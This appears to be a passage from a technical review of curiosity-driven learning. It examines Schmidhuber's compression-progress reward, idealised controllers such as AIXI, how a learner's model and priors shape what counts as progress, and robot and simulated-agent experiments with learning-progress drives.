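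Compression progress needs only a history and a compressor, not the list of hypotheses that information gain requires. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, show a drawback of this using an agent with two buttons. One reveals an unknown fact about the world, either 0 or 1, and the other gives the result of a single coin toss. Whichever button the agent presses first, the same result then repeats forever. If the agent knows which button does what, information gain is one bit for the fact and zero for the coin. A compressor that sees only the history finds a repeated digit in both cases. They prove that for any exact compressor chosen in advance, the buttons can be wired so that an agent can earn the most possible compression progress without ever learning the fact. They don't claim that every such agent would miss it, and they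 leave open what happens if the compressor knows which worlds are possible.

Schmidhuber points out that the decimals of π look random to any simple statistical learner, although a short program generates them all. An agent that only considers how often digits follow one another will conclude that the digits are noise, while an agent that searches among programs could find the rule.

### A limit on the total reward

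It follows from Schmidhuber's definition that there is a limit on what an agent can earn in its life. This is a derivation from his formula and not a theorem of his. Each new observation makes the history longer, and the old compressor needs some extra bits to encode it. Call these bits the arrival charge:

arrival charge at t = C(p(t − 1), h(≤ t)) − C(p(t − 1), h(≤ t − 1))

The reward at t is then the arrival charge, plus the code length before the observation, minus the code length after the compressor has updated. When we add up the rewards of a lifetime, each code length in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and they cancel:

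total reward = starting length + all arrival charges − final length

The agent with the lamp starts with a 10-bit instruction and adds one bit for each of 64 presses. Its final description is 38 bits long, so its total reward is 10 + 64 − 38 = 36 bits. With a random lamp, the final description is 74 bits long and the total reward is zero.

If the history stops growing, no new data lengthens its description, and the agent can get reward only by shortening the description it already has. That description can't become shorter than the shortest program that produces the history, so the total reward is finite, though nobody can compute in general how much is left.

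For the total reward to grow without limit, the number of bits the compressor uses to encode observations as they arrive must exceed the final compressed length by an ever-larger amount, with no upper bound. This requires an endless supply of data that the compressor first encodes badly and later encodes well. Static does not qualify because it never becomes more compressible, and a dark room does not because it takes almost no bits to encode from the start. New regularities would qualify, and so would an encrypted stream whose key turns up later. If the compressor never uses more bits for an observation than its raw size, a person who takes in 100,000 bits per second for three billion seconds can receive a total reward of at most about 3 × 10¹⁴ bits.

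An agent that learns late gets more reward, because the number of bits used to encode each observation on arrival depends on how bad the compressor was at the time. The agent gets one bit of reward if it finds the lamp's rule at the 29th press and 100 bits if it does so at the 128th, though it ends up with the same 38-bit program either way. The total reward therefore reflects how much the agent has had to correct, and is a poor measure of how much it knows.

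Information gain has a different limit, since its expected total can't exceed the agent's initial uncertainty. Viteri and colleagues describe a machine with an alarm that may ring once, after an unknown delay, or never. The agent assigns a probability of one half to "never", and a quarter, an eighth and so on to successive moments. Its initial uncertainty is two bits, and over unlimited time it expects to gain two bits whatever it does. Inspecting the machine would reveal at once whether the alarm will ever ring, but an agent that only cares about its lifetime total has no reason to prefer this to waiting. An agent that discounts later rewards would inspect the machine to gain the information sooner.

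### What remains if the compressor is ideal

Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which dates from the 1960s, describes the ideal that Schmidhuber has in mind. Solomonoff's predictor combines every probability distribution that a program can enumerate, and gives each one a fixed positive weight:

ξ(q) = w₁μ₁(q) + w₂μ₂(q) + w₃μ₃(q) + …

Here q is a sequence of observations, μ₁, μ₂ and so on are the distributions, and the weights add up to at most one. Distributions that predict badly lose influence as data accumulate. Since the list is infinite, no computer can run the predictor exactly.

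Whether an agent with such a compressor would still be curious depends on what we count as the compressor. If we count the whole procedure, the compressor never changes and gives each history a single code length. Both of Schmidhuber's formulas, the one for each step and the one in the compressor's cycle, then subtract a number from itself, so the reward is always zero.

Another option is to measure the length of the program the agent has stored and assume that it is always the shortest program for the history so far. That program may stop being the shortest as soon as new data come in. The step formula compares the old program with the new one after every observation. In the lamp's simple language, the list and the rule are equally long at the 28th press, and the agent switches to the rule at the 29th. It receives a reward of one bit at that press and nothing before or after.

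The cycle formula applies the previous cycle's program to a history that may have grown a great deal since then. If the compressor first reads the history at the 64th press, the old program is still the list, and the agent earns 36 bits. At the next reading the program is already the rule, and the agent earns nothing. The two formulas therefore agree if the compressor reads the history after every observation. Otherwise, an equally ideal learner can earn more by updating less often. If no data have arrived between two cycles, the cycle formula gives no reward.

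A learner that updates its probabilities exactly, by Bayes' rule, also keeps its reward. Houthooft and colleagues calculate that its compression progress equals the information gain with the old and new beliefs exchanged, which is positive whenever the beliefs change. If an observation rules out a hypothesis that the agent had thought possible, this reversed measure is infinite, while the ordinary information gain remains finite. This is because the hypothesis gave the observation zero probability, and encoding an event with zero probability would take infinitely many bits. Houthooft and colleagues used bell-shaped beliefs, which never rule anything out completely, and noticed no significant difference between the two measures in their experiments. They explain that the measures are nearly equal when each update is small.

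An exact learner's reward may also depend on the programming language. Viteri and colleagues consider a learner that always finds the shortest description of its history, consisting of a model and a program that reconstructs the history from the model. They construct two languages, each general enough to express any program almost as briefly as any other language can.

- In one of them, the best model is always a copy of the entire history. Each new observation makes the copy out of date, and the agent earns at least one bit by replacing it, so its total reward is infinite whatever it does, even if it watches static for ever.
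- In the other, the best model is always empty. The agent earns a reward once, for discarding the model it started with, and then never again.

The endless reward in the first language satisfies the condition on arrival charges, because the outdated copy encodes each new history badly and the fresh copy encodes it well. But the agent has discovered nothing, so endless compression progress does not guarantee endless discovery, at least for a learner of this kind.

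Schmidhuber says from the outset that data are interesting to an observer who is "self-improving, but computationally limited". The calculations above suggest that much of the reward depends on these limits, since an agent that instantly found the shortest description would have little left to earn, apart from effects of the language and the timing. When he discusses the best possible controller, he does rule out a compressor as powerful as Kolmogorov's, but his reason is that the controller's reward has to be computable.

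### Ideal controllers

The controller's objective is to maximise the intrinsic reward it expects to receive during the rest of its life:

u(t) = expected value of r(t + 1) + r(t + 2) + … + r(T), given the history up to t

T is the time of its death. To maximise this sum, the controller has to predict how the reward for each activity will fade. Schmidhuber notes that traditional reinforcement learning algorithms are not guaranteed to do this optimally, and he turns to two idealised machines.

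Marcus Hutter's AIXI extends Solomonoff's predictor to the effects of actions. At each step it finds the sequence of actions with the highest predicted reward up to some horizon, carries out the first action, and calculates again. In any class of worlds where some single policy can eventually do as well on average as an agent that knows the world's true probabilities, AIXI does so too. AIXI needs unlimited computing time. Hutter's computable version doesn't, but it may be slower than other methods by an enormous constant factor.

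Schmidhuber's Gödel machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving program and a program that searches for proofs. It also has axioms that describe its hardware, its code and its objective, which could be the sum above. When it finds a proof that a change to its code would serve the objective, it makes the change, and it can rewrite the proof searcher in the same way. Schmidhuber argues that such a change is the best available, because the proof must show that making it is better than continuing to search. But the machine will never make a helpful change if its axioms can't prove that the change would help.

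If such machines are optimal, they should discover for themselves when curiosity helps them reach external goals, without anyone building it in. Schmidhuber argues that building it in is still useful because real agents have limited computing power, and it saves them a constant but possibly huge amount of computation. On this argument, the drive is useful because it serves other goals.

Other researchers have rewarded ideal agents directly for knowledge. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) discusses two such agents, both using a universal mixture like Solomonoff's. One seeks observations with high entropy, which are hard to predict, and the other seeks information gain. In deterministic worlds that a program can compute, both eventually learn to act optimally, and the information-seeking agent also learns what would have happened if it had acted differently.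 In worlds with real randomness, the entropy-seeking agent is drawn to noise, a problem that Viteri and colleagues recall from earlier work.

AIXI and the Gödel machine can maximise almost any reward, so their optimality does not justify choosing compression progress. Someone using this reward still has to choose the compressor, its training algorithm, whether running time counts, how to compare the old description length with the new one, and how far ahead the agent should plan. Schmidhuber writes that an optimal controller would do its best within the limits of both the compressor and the algorithm that improves it. It would abandon even data it could compress if compressing other data took less effort.

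Solomonoff's mixture also requires weights, which are usually chosen to favor distributions with shorter programs. The length of a program depends on the computer it runs on, and Herrmann and Schmidhuber concede that it is difficult to justify singling out any computer as the "most basic" or "most universal". The shortest descriptions of any history on two reference computers differ in length by at most a constant number of bits, but the constant can be large compared with everything an agent observes in its life.

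## How the choice of learner decides what counts as progress

A real agent can't find the shortest program for its history, so it relies on a predictor that picks up some regularities and misses others. Schmidhuber describes predictors ranging from a linear formula that calculates the next input from the present one to a recurrent neural network, which carries a memory from step to step and can use the whole history.

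Suppose the lamp that repeats every eight presses follows the pattern off, off, off, on, off, on, on, on. A learner that remembers only the last two presses can never predict it better than chance, because after any pair of states the lamp is on once per cycle and off once. A learner that remembers three presses can predict every press, since each run of three states occurs at only one place in the cycle. The first learner can therefore make no more progress on the lamp than on static, however long it watches, while the second can make progress by learning the pattern.

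### The same rule as noise and as a lesson

The effect also appears in large neural networks. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) studied elementary cellular automata, which are rows of black and white cells. At each step, a fixed rule sets each cell's next colour from its current colour and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules. They filled rows of 64 cells at random, applied one rule 48 times, and trained the kind of network used in language models to predict the final row from the first. They used 100 million tokens of data for each rule.

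Under rule 15, which produces periodic patterns, the networks' error dropped quickly and levelled off. Under rule 54, whose patterns are complicated but partly understandable, the error kept falling slowly as the researchers used more computation. Under rule 30, the error did not fall at all. An agent with such a network and a progress reward would soon stop studying rule 15, spend a long time on rule 54 and avoid rule 30 as it avoids a noisy screen.

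Yet rule 30 is no longer than the other rules, since each is a table with eight entries, one for each colouring of three neighbouring cells. A learner that tried all 256 rules and simulated 48 steps of each would identify rule 30 after a few examples, and could then predict every final row exactly. When Finzi and colleagues applied rule 30 for only eight steps, a network did learn to predict the outcome as well as possible. When they trained a network to work backwards from the outcome to the starting row, it fell short of the best possible score.

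Finzi and colleagues use such results to define how much structure a dataset holds for an observer with limited computing time. Among all programs that run within the time limit, they take the one that gives the shortest total description of the data, counting the program and the encoded data together. The program's length is the structure, which they call epiplexity, and the rest is noise for that observer. They can't search all programs, so they estimate the structure from a network's training record:

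structure ≈ sum over all examples of (loss when the example arrived − loss on it under the final network)

The loss is the number of bits the network needs to encode an example, so the sum is the network's total learning progress over its training. It matches the total reward derived earlier from Schmidhuber's formula, except that it leaves out the length of the network itself. Finzi and colleagues call the estimate heuristic. It is usually several times larger than a stricter estimate they also calculate, although the two mostly rank datasets the same way.

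The order of the data matters too. In one experiment, networks were trained on the same collection of chess games in two formats, one with the moves before the final position and the other with the final position first. Replaying the moves gives the final position, but inferring the moves from the position is much harder. The networks trained with the position first ended with a higher loss but extracted more structure, even though classical information theory assigns both formats the same content.

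A weaker learner can find more to learn than a stronger one. In Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells evolves by a few simple rules, and small patterns move and collide in regular ways. An observer with unlimited computing power can just run the rules, but a limited observer does better to learn the kinds of pattern and how each behaves, which is much more to learn than the rules.

### What the error measure pays for

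Two agents with identical networks can still disagree about where progress lies if they measure error differently. Suppose an agent can practise predicting either of two sensor readings, with these invented results:

| Reading | Typical error before | Typical error after | Fall in squared error | Bits saved per reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Fine | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0099 | 3.3 |

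The last column assumes that the errors follow a bell curve whose width the learner knows. An agent rewarded for the fall in squared error gets about 76 times as much from the coarse reading as from the fine one, while an agent rewarded for saved bits prefers the fine one. The reward in *Beyond Noisy-TVs* depends on the logarithms of errors, so it would also favour the fine reading. Squared error also has the drawback of depending on units. If the builder switches from metres to centimetres, the reward grows 10,000-fold, but the number of bits saved stays the same.

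The error also depends on which aspects of the world the learner has to predict. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) compared several choices in 54 simulated environments, 48 of them Atari games. The agents earned reward for the prediction error itself, not for a decrease in it, so the study doesn't test a progress drive. But progress is a difference between two errors, so anyone building a progress drive has to make the same choice.

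In one version the agent predicted the raw pixels of the next image. In the others, a network first turned each image into a short list of numbers, or features, and the agent predicted the next list. One network had random weights and was never trained. Another, a variational autoencoder, learned to summarise images. The third used inverse-dynamics features, a method from *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017). This network learns to infer from two successive images which action the agent took between them, so it keeps only what helps it recognise the agent's own actions.

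Burda and colleagues judged the agents by their game scores, which the agents did not receive as reward. Predicting pixels worked badly everywhere, probably because small irrelevant details dominated the error. Agents with inverse-dynamics features outscored a randomly acting agent in 75 percent of the Atari games, and agents with random features did so in 70 percent. Inverse-dynamics features outscored random features in only 55 percent of the games.

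After practice on the first level of Super Mario Bros., both kinds of agent had a head start on the second level, which looks similar. Only the agent with inverse-dynamics features had a head start on the third, which has a night-time colour scheme. This is a single comparison from one game, and Burda and colleagues ask for more analysis before generalising from it.

"Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning" lists three desirable properties of features: they should be compact, stable and sufficient, where sufficient means containing all the important information. But someone has to decide what is important. With inverse-dynamics features, it is whatever the agent can affect. An agent that watches the sky through a fixed telescope can't move the planets, so its features could omit them, and it would then get no reward for working out their orbits.

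Burda and colleagues also warn that an error-seeking agent can get trapped, like the robot that bounces off the wall, if its learning algorithm is poor, its class of models is too simple or its view of the world is incomplete. A progress-driven agent avoids the trap, but only by giving up on whatever its learner is too weak to learn, as a network would with rule 30.

Herrmann and Schmidhuber concede that learning progress depends on the chosen objective and that many objectives are not rich enough to support open-ended learning. They see the negative log-likelihood, which is the number of bits a model needs to encode what happened, as a natural default. It is already the dominant objective for language models and for models that predict an agent's surroundings. They write that one can argue it succeeds because learning and compression are so closely connected. Another reason to use it, given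 in the table, is that bits saved do not depend on units.

This is a good argument against squared error in arbitrary units, but it settles only part of the choice of learner. The squared error that Burda and colleagues used is a form of log-likelihood for a learner that assumes equal noise in every feature. All their agents therefore had the same kind of objective, and they behaved differently because they predicted different things. A log-likelihood over pixels also weights every pixel equally. A learner that saves a tenth of a bit on each of 3,000 pixels of wallpaper saves 300 bits per image, whereas a ball that covers four pixels takes only 32 bits to encode at eight bits a pixel.

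### What the learner expects in advance

A learner's progress also depends on its prior, the assumptions it starts with. The prior is easy to see in the experiments of *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* because the researchers created it separately. They generated many environments from a distribution they chose, acted in them at random, and trained a network to predict what would happen. They then froze the network, so it could adapt to a new environment only through its record of events there.

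One environment was the game Mastermind, in which a player guesses a secret row of coloured pegs and learns how many are right. With six colours and four positions, an exact learner can list all 1,296 possible codes and strike out those that contradict the answers. In a noisy version, each game had one "evil" colour, and any peg of that colour in a guess turned into a random one before the player got an answer. Agents rewarded for surprise did worse in this version than agents that guessed at random, while agents rewarded for improved predictions still did well. In another test, the agents measured an unknown surface divided into noisy and quiet tiles in a checkerboard pattern. Those rewarded for improved predictions did as well as agents trained directly on the final test score.

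These results are encouraging for progress rewards, but the network's training data included the evil colour and the checkerboard. The researchers expect a frozen learner to do worse when a curious agent gives it records that are more informative than the random ones it trained on. They also note that such a learner can hold only a limited record, and that its predictions improve less and less as the record grows. Progress could therefore stop while there is still much to learn about the world.

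The form of the learner also sets a limit. They prove that no reward built from finitely many of the frozen network's predictions equals the information gain on average in every environment where each state depends randomly on the previous one. They show this by constructing two such environments where the average reward is the same but the agent learns more in one than in the other.

### Forecasting the next discovery

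All of these rewards measure progress after the learner has done the work. An agent choosing among many subjects would benefit from knowing in advance which ones will yield progress, and Herrmann and Schmidhuber ask how well its past progress predicts this.

Their main tool is the complexity profile. It describes a string of bits made up of the agent's compressed history and a new object. For each time limit, it gives the length of the shortest program that prints the string within that limit. For a million binary digits of π, a program with very little time has to contain the digits, so the profile starts at about a million bits. With more time, a short program can calculate them, and the profile drops steeply. For static, the profile stays flat however much time is available. Each drop is a discovery that takes a certain amount of computation.

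They attach the object to the history because the object may shorten the description of what the agent already knew. They consider such an object more interesting than one that is regular only in itself or not at all.

To forecast drops, they split each description into a model, which describes a set of strings, and an index, which picks out one string from the set. If the model becomes one bit longer and the set only halves, the index becomes one bit shorter and the total stays the same. Herrmann and Schmidhuber liken this to a neural network that is merely memorising. If the set shrinks faster, the total falls, and the learner has found some structure. Let m be the model's length at the last drop and t the length up to which the agent has searched since. They call t − m the stagnation length, and they prove that

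chance of a further drop ≈ 2^−(t − m)

So each bit of additional searching without success halves the chance that another discovery will follow.

The proof counts strings. If the shortest description of a string has k bits and the model accounts for m of them, the other k − m bits are random, and there are about 2^(k − m) such strings. Each additional bit of structure leaves one less random bit, which halves the number of strings. Suppose k is 100 and m is 20, and the agent has searched up to t = 30. About 2^80 strings have no further drop and about 2^71 have one, so the odds of a further drop are roughly one in 500. At t = 31, they are roughly one in 1,000.

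Under this result, the most promising subject is the one that produced a discovery most recently, and the size and number of earlier drops hardly matter. Herrmann and Schmidhuber contrast this with methods such as Baranes and Oudeyer's, which rely mainly on the size of recent progress.

The formula holds only up to a factor that can grow as a power of the string's length. For a string of 1,000 bits, such a factor could easily outweigh odds of one in 500, so the halving shows clearly only when the stagnation is long. Stagnation is measured in bits, which Herrmann and Schmidhuber convert into running time using the Busy Beaver function, the longest time that any program of a given length can run before it halts. This function grows faster than any function a computer can calculate, so a scientist who has been stuck for a year can't work out how many bits that amounts to.

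### Three assumptions about the world

The forecast also depends on which strings are likely to occur. Herrmann and Schmidhuber compare three priors, which they explain by imagining a monkey typing at random. Under the length prior, the monkey types the string itself, so all strings of the same length are equally likely. Under the algorithmic prior, which is Solomonoff's, it types a program that outputs the string, so strings with short programs are more likely. The speed prior also makes a string less likely if its program takes a long time to run.

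Here are the forecasts for the example above, calculated from their formulas with the unknown factors set to one:

| Prior | Chance of a further drop | Bits saved if one comes | Expected saving in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 1 in 500 | 2 | 0.004 |
| Algorithmic | 1 in 8 | 35 | 4 |
| Speed | close to 0 | 35 | close to 0 |

The expected saving differs by a factor of about a thousand between the two upper rows, although the agent has seen the same thing in both. An agent with the length prior should leave, while one with the algorithmic prior might well stay. An agent with the speed prior assumes that if a better compression existed, it would already have found it. Herrmann and Schmidhuber regard this extreme pessimism as partly an artefact of Busy Beaver running times.

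To test whether the trends hold at realistic running times, they ran every program up to a certain length, for at most 100,000 steps each, in three simple systems that can compute anything a computer can.

| System | What counts as a program | Programs run |
|---|---|---|
| 2-Tag | Rules that shorten a word at the front and extend it at the back | about 120 million |
| Rule 110 | A starting pattern of up to 25 cells on a ring of 512, which then evolves by one fixed rule | about 34 million |
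| Brainfuck | A sequence of up to 11 instructions, drawn from seven | about 2.3 billion |

A profile could be drawn for any output that several programs with different running times produced. The outputs were then weighted by each of the three priors. In all three systems, the longer the profile had been flat, the less progress remained on average. Recent progress was an especially good sign of further progress under the algorithmic prior. Under the speed prior, more progress remained than theory predicts, particularly for Rule 110, where no program finishes very quickly.

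Since the systems are so different, the trend is probably not a quirk of one programming language. But the outputs all come from tiny programs, and Herrmann and Schmidhuber found the short descriptions by exhaustive search, which no learner in a rich world could do. To apply the results to machine learning, they assume that a well-calibrated system stays close to the best possible profile. The networks trained on rule 30 did not stay close to it, since they made no progress even though a short program can calculate each final row with only 3,072 cell updates. If an agent used such a network and abandoned whatever had stagnated, it would abandon rule 30 along with the static.

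Herrmann and Schmidhuber then ask how a world must be structured for progress never to end. Under their priors only the latest discovery matters, but they don't expect a long, steady series of discoveries in biology or climate science to stop abruptly. They suspect that such subjects contain regularities at every scale, so that each discovery uncovers new puzzles. They call this scale-free emergence. Nobody has yet defined a prior that favours such worlds.

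The Game of Life and the Mandelbrot set, a fractal that shows new detail at every magnification, both come from very short programs. A learner with unlimited computing power could find the program for either one and have little left to discover. Only a learner that can't run the rules far enough can keep finding new layers of structure, so we can't tell from a description of the world alone whether progress will end.

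### A universal compressor

Someone who wants to remove this dependence might build the agent around a universal compressor, one that can use any program at all, and there is a theorem to support the idea. The invariance theorem states that for any two universal machines, A and B, there is a constant c such that for every string x

|K_A(x) − K_B(x)| ≤ c

K_A(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x on machine A, and K_B(x) is the same for B. The two lengths differ by at most a constant that depends on the machines and not on x, because a program for B can imitate A. Any program for A runs on B with this imitator placed in front of it, so B needs at most the imitator's length in extra bits. The same holds in the other direction.

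As a history grows, the theorem's constant c becomes a negligible share of it, so two ideal learners with the same long history can compress it by nearly the same proportion. An ideal learner will therefore eventually find the lamp's pattern, whichever universal machine it uses. The learner that remembers two presses is not universal, and it will never find the pattern.

For an agent with a limited life, however, the constant can decide whether it makes any progress at all. In the language used for the lamp earlier, the instruction to repeat a block took 30 bits, and the rule became shorter than the list at the 29th press. Suppose another universal language has no such instruction, and an agent needs 1,030 bits to write one. The rule then becomes shorter than the list only at the 1,029th press. An agent that gives up after 500 presses makes no compression progress and has no reason to prefer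 the lamp to static. A builder can also use the constant deliberately, by assigning short instructions to the kinds of pattern that the agent should notice first. The theorem allows this for any finite list of patterns.

The theorem also does not account for computing time. Cryptographers use pseudorandom generators, programs that stretch a short random seed into a long string. The shortest description of the string is the seed plus the generator, perhaps a few thousand bits. Finzi and colleagues prove that if secure generators exist, as most cryptographers believe, the string looks almost entirely random to an observer who lacks the seed and has only a realistic (polynomial) amount of computing time. Such an observer needs nearly a million bits to describe a million-bit output. The gap between the two description lengths grows with the output, so no constant can bound it.

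Universal learning algorithms have constant slowdowns, which raise a similar difficulty. Schmidhuber leaves open how an agent with, say, 10 trillion operations per second should best use them.

Finally, the theorem compares two machines on the same string, whereas curious agents choose what they observe. Suppose two agents differ only in the programming language of their compressors. One makes its first compression progress on the lamp at the 29th press and stays. The other has made none by then and leaves for the toy, where it learns things that make further discoveries easier. A thousand-bit difference in the length of one instruction has given the agents different histories, and the theorem does not limit how far those histories can diverge.

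## How the choice of task space decides what can be discovered

An agent can make progress only on things it can try and observe, whatever learning algorithm it uses. A robot's builder sets these limits by choosing the robot's movements, its sensors and, in later systems, the kinds of goals the robot can set itself.

### A robot dog on a play mat

The playground experiment shows how much a progress drive can do within such limits. Oudeyer and colleagues ran Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity on a Sony AIBO robot dog, which they put on a baby's play mat. An earlier account, *The Playground Experiment* by Oudeyer, Kaplan and colleagues (2004), lists one toy the robot could bite and one it could bash.

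The robot could not walk. It could turn its head, bash with a leg, or crouch and bite in the direction it was looking, and it could combine turning its head with either of the other two. To choose an action, it set five numbers:

- the horizontal and vertical angle of the head
- the strength and the angle of the bash
- the depth of the crouch before a bite

Each number was between 0 and 1, or −1 to leave that movement out. A built-in controller ran the individual motors.

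The robot had three sensors, each giving a 0 or a 1. The first detected whether a toy was in view, using black-and-white patterns stuck on the toys. A sensor in the cheek detected whether something was in the mouth, and an infrared sensor on the head detected whether something was swinging in front of the robot. The learner had to predict the sensors' next values from their present values and the five motor numbers.

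At first the robot had no information about how its movements and sensors were related. To find out that a bash makes a toy swing, for example, it had to bash in the right direction and look that way. Most random actions would have had no effect that the biting and swinging sensors could detect.

Each action took about a second, and the toys came to rest before the robot acted again. The researchers wanted an environment without memory so that the robot could learn it in a reasonable time and without planning ahead. A single run already took nearly a day.

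In the run described in most detail, the robot first tried everything about equally often. It then spent a while only moving its head, then biting in all directions, then bashing without looking anywhere in particular. Next it moved its gaze around one of the toys, learning how the toy left and re-entered its field of view. Then it concentrated on biting the toy it could bite, often successfully, and finally on bashing the other toy while looking at it.

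To see how typical this was, the researchers recorded several thousand actions of the real robot and trained a program to predict the sensor readings. They then ran the robot's algorithm 200 times in this simulated playground, which was accurate only because the real one had no memory. The complete sequence appeared in 34 percent of the runs. In this sequence the robot starts by just looking, and for both biting and bashing it goes through an undirected phase before it aims at the right toy. All 200 runs had a period of frequent successful biting, and 78 percent had one of successful bashing. Biting usually came before bashing, but in some runs bashing came first.

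Nobody had programmed the robot to bite that toy. The progress drive made it concentrate on one activity at a time and determined when it moved on. A robot acting at random would have shown no such phases. The researchers consider 34 percent high, given how many orders were possible, but do not report how often a robot with another kind of curiosity would have followed the same sequence.

The activities came from the researchers, who had built the biting movement and a sensor that detects when the robot has something in its mouth. The robot's three sensors had two values each, which allowed only eight combinations, so it could learn at most which combination follows each action. It could not become curious about how heavy a toy was or which way it swung.

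The order of the activities also depended partly on this repertoire. The researchers point out that looking involves two numbers, biting three and bashing four, and that the activities usually appeared in that order. If the number of numbers explains the order, fixing the strength and angle of the bash in advance would have made bashing simpler than biting, and the robot would probably have bashed before it bit.

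Oudeyer and colleagues write that they deliberately chose simple spaces, and that designing spaces that lead to more complex behaviour "raises several difficult issues". One is whether to separate perception from movement, since a robot can detect some regularities only by moving in a particular way. Another is how skills are built from other skills. In the systems they review, the designers had fixed the levels of the skill hierarchy in advance. They also ask whether goals could emerge in a system like theirs, which only predicts the effects of its actions.

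### Choosing goals instead of movements

Later systems let the robot choose among goals, partly because exploring movements becomes impractical in a complicated body. Baranes and Oudeyer (2013), in *Active Learning of Inverse Models with Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration in Robots*, estimate that RIAC, their improved version of Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity, works only up to about nine or ten control dimensions, because it needs enough examples in each region to measure progress there.

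If a robot tries only three settings for each of the 15 joints in its arm, there are more than 14 million possible postures. If only the hand's position matters, and a grid of 20 by 20 squares is precise enough, there are only 400 positions to learn. Many postures put the hand in the same place, so a robot that explores postures spends much of its time on different ways of doing the same thing. Baranes and Oudeyer give the example of learning ten ways to push a ball forward instead of learning to push it in ten directions.

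Their algorithm, SAGG-RIAC, explores the positions directly:

1. The robot picks a goal in the task space, usually from a region where its competence has recently changed the most.
2. It works out a movement from what it has learned about similar goals, and adjusts the movement to get closer.
3. It measures how close it came and updates its estimate of progress in that region.

They tested this on an arm with many joints, a four-legged robot learning to walk in all directions, and an arm that controlled a fishing rod with a flexible line. Exploring goals could be much faster than exploring movements, and choosing goals by competence progress was significantly more efficient than choosing them at random. The robot also learned which parts of the task space it could not reach, so if a builder draws the boundaries too wide, the robot only wastes some attempts.

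Setting the limits of a task space too narrowly, or leaving out a dimension, does more damage than setting the limits too widely. If the coordinates describe only where the fishing line lands, the robot can never set itself the goal of casting gently. With SAGG-RIAC, an engineer doesn't have to write thousands of rewards, because a single distance measure gives a reward for every point in the space. But someone still has to choose the coordinates, their limits and the distance measure. In these experiments the researchers also reduced the number of motor dimensions with built-in patterns of coordinated movement, and returned the robot to a resting position before each attempt.

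### A goal space for each object

A robot among many objects needs a larger task space. *Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration Processes with Automatic Curriculum Learning* (Forestier, Portelas and colleagues, 2017) gives the agent a separate goal space for each object. A goal is a position or path for that object, and the agent scores higher the closer the object comes to it. The agent chooses an object, with a probability mostly proportional to its recent progress in moving that object, and then a random goal for it. It looks up the past movement that came closest to this goal and tries a variation. It also stores what happened to every object, so if it tries to move a ball left and the ball goes right, it still learns how to move the ball right.

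They tested this in three settings. One was a simulated arm that could pick up a stick with a magnet and use it to fetch a toy. Another was a small Minecraft world where a pickaxe breaks diamond blocks in front of a cart. The third was a humanoid robot with joysticks, much like the one described at the start. All three included objects that the agent could not control. In the first setting, these made up 10 of the 15 objects, including a simulated cat and dog that wandered at random.

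The table gives the median percentage of possible positions into which the agents had moved three of the objects.

| How the agent chose what to practise | Magnetic stick | Pickaxe | Left joystick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random movements | 0 | 6 | 4.7 |
| Goals only for one complex object of interest to the engineer | 0 | 7 | 3.3 |
| Random goals in one space for all objects together | 11 | 15 | 0.1 |
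| A random object each time | 36 | 35 | 18 |
| The object with the most progress | 61 | 45 | 22 |
| Objects in an order set by hand | 67 | 51 | 26 |

The agents that pursued only the most interesting object failed because they had no way to discover the tools. In the Minecraft world, agents acting at random found the pickaxe in 0.04 percent of episodes and never moved the cart in 800,000 episodes. Agents that practised moving to different places found the pickaxe in about 10 percent of episodes. Practising with the pickaxe broke a block in about 1 percent, and practising with the blocks moved the cart in about 8 percent. Agents driven by learning progress found this route without being given it. They did nearly as well as agents that practised in a hand-made order, even though whoever wrote that order already knew the solution and had left out the useless objects.

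Progress also matters less than these figures suggest. In the simulated arm world, when the researchers removed the objects that the agent could not control, choosing objects at random worked about as well as choosing them by progress. So the progress signal there mainly kept the agent away from the cat, the dog and the immovable objects.

The division into objects seems to matter more, since agents with a single space did far worse even than those that picked objects at random. But the agents also differed in how they varied their movements, which confounds the comparison. Agents with separate spaces varied a movement only from the moment the target object began to move, so they kept hold of the stick while trying something new. Agents with a single space varied the whole movement and often missed the stick. When Forestier and colleagues made the progress-driven agents vary the whole movement,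 their median for the stick dropped from 62 to 13 percent, close to the 11 percent of the agents with a single space. So for this object, most of the advantage came from how the agents varied their movements. That method also depends on the division into objects, because the agent has to know which object it is trying to move and when that object starts moving.

How the builder describes each object can decide whether the agent learns anything about it. The joysticks spring back when the robot lets go, so if a goal specified only an object's final position, the joystick would always end in the same place and the robot could make no progress in controlling it. The researchers therefore used each object's whole path as the goal. This made the goal spaces much larger, and the robot's hand had so many paths to learn that it remained a source of progress for a very long time.

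In these experiments the robot received a perceptual system that already separated the objects, with a camera to track the ball and sensors to read the joysticks. The drive determined which object the robot practised with, but an object that the system did not track could not become a goal.

### Choosing environments

A program can also use progress to choose the environment in which an agent trains. In *Teacher algorithms for curriculum learning of Deep RL in continuously parameterized environments*, Portelas, Colas and colleagues (2019) trained simulated walkers on obstacle courses. In one series of courses, two numbers set the average height of the stumps and the distance between them. Their algorithm, ALP-GMM, chooses these numbers without prior information about what the walker can do.

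After each course, it finds the most similar earlier course and calculates the absolute difference between the two scores:

progress = | new score − score on the nearest earlier course |

It then clusters the last 250 courses by their settings and progress, and draws most new courses from the clusters with high progress. It picks one course in five at random.

The researchers tested what happens when more of the task space is impossible. They raised the limit on stump height from 3 to 4 and then to 5, which added courses that the walker could not complete, and always tested it on the same 50 courses from the original range. These are the average percentages of courses mastered after 20 million steps, over 32 runs:

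| Limit on stump height | ALP-GMM | RIAC | Random courses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 39.6 | 32.1 | 18.2 |
| 4 | 38.6 | 23.2 | 17.4 |
| 5 | 34.3 | 20.5 | 12.6 |

RIAC also uses progress, but it divides the space into boxes, and it lost over a third of its performance. ALP-GMM lost much less. Portelas and colleagues call ALP-GMM robust because its losses were not statistically significant, but a test on 32 runs with variable results could have missed a real loss.

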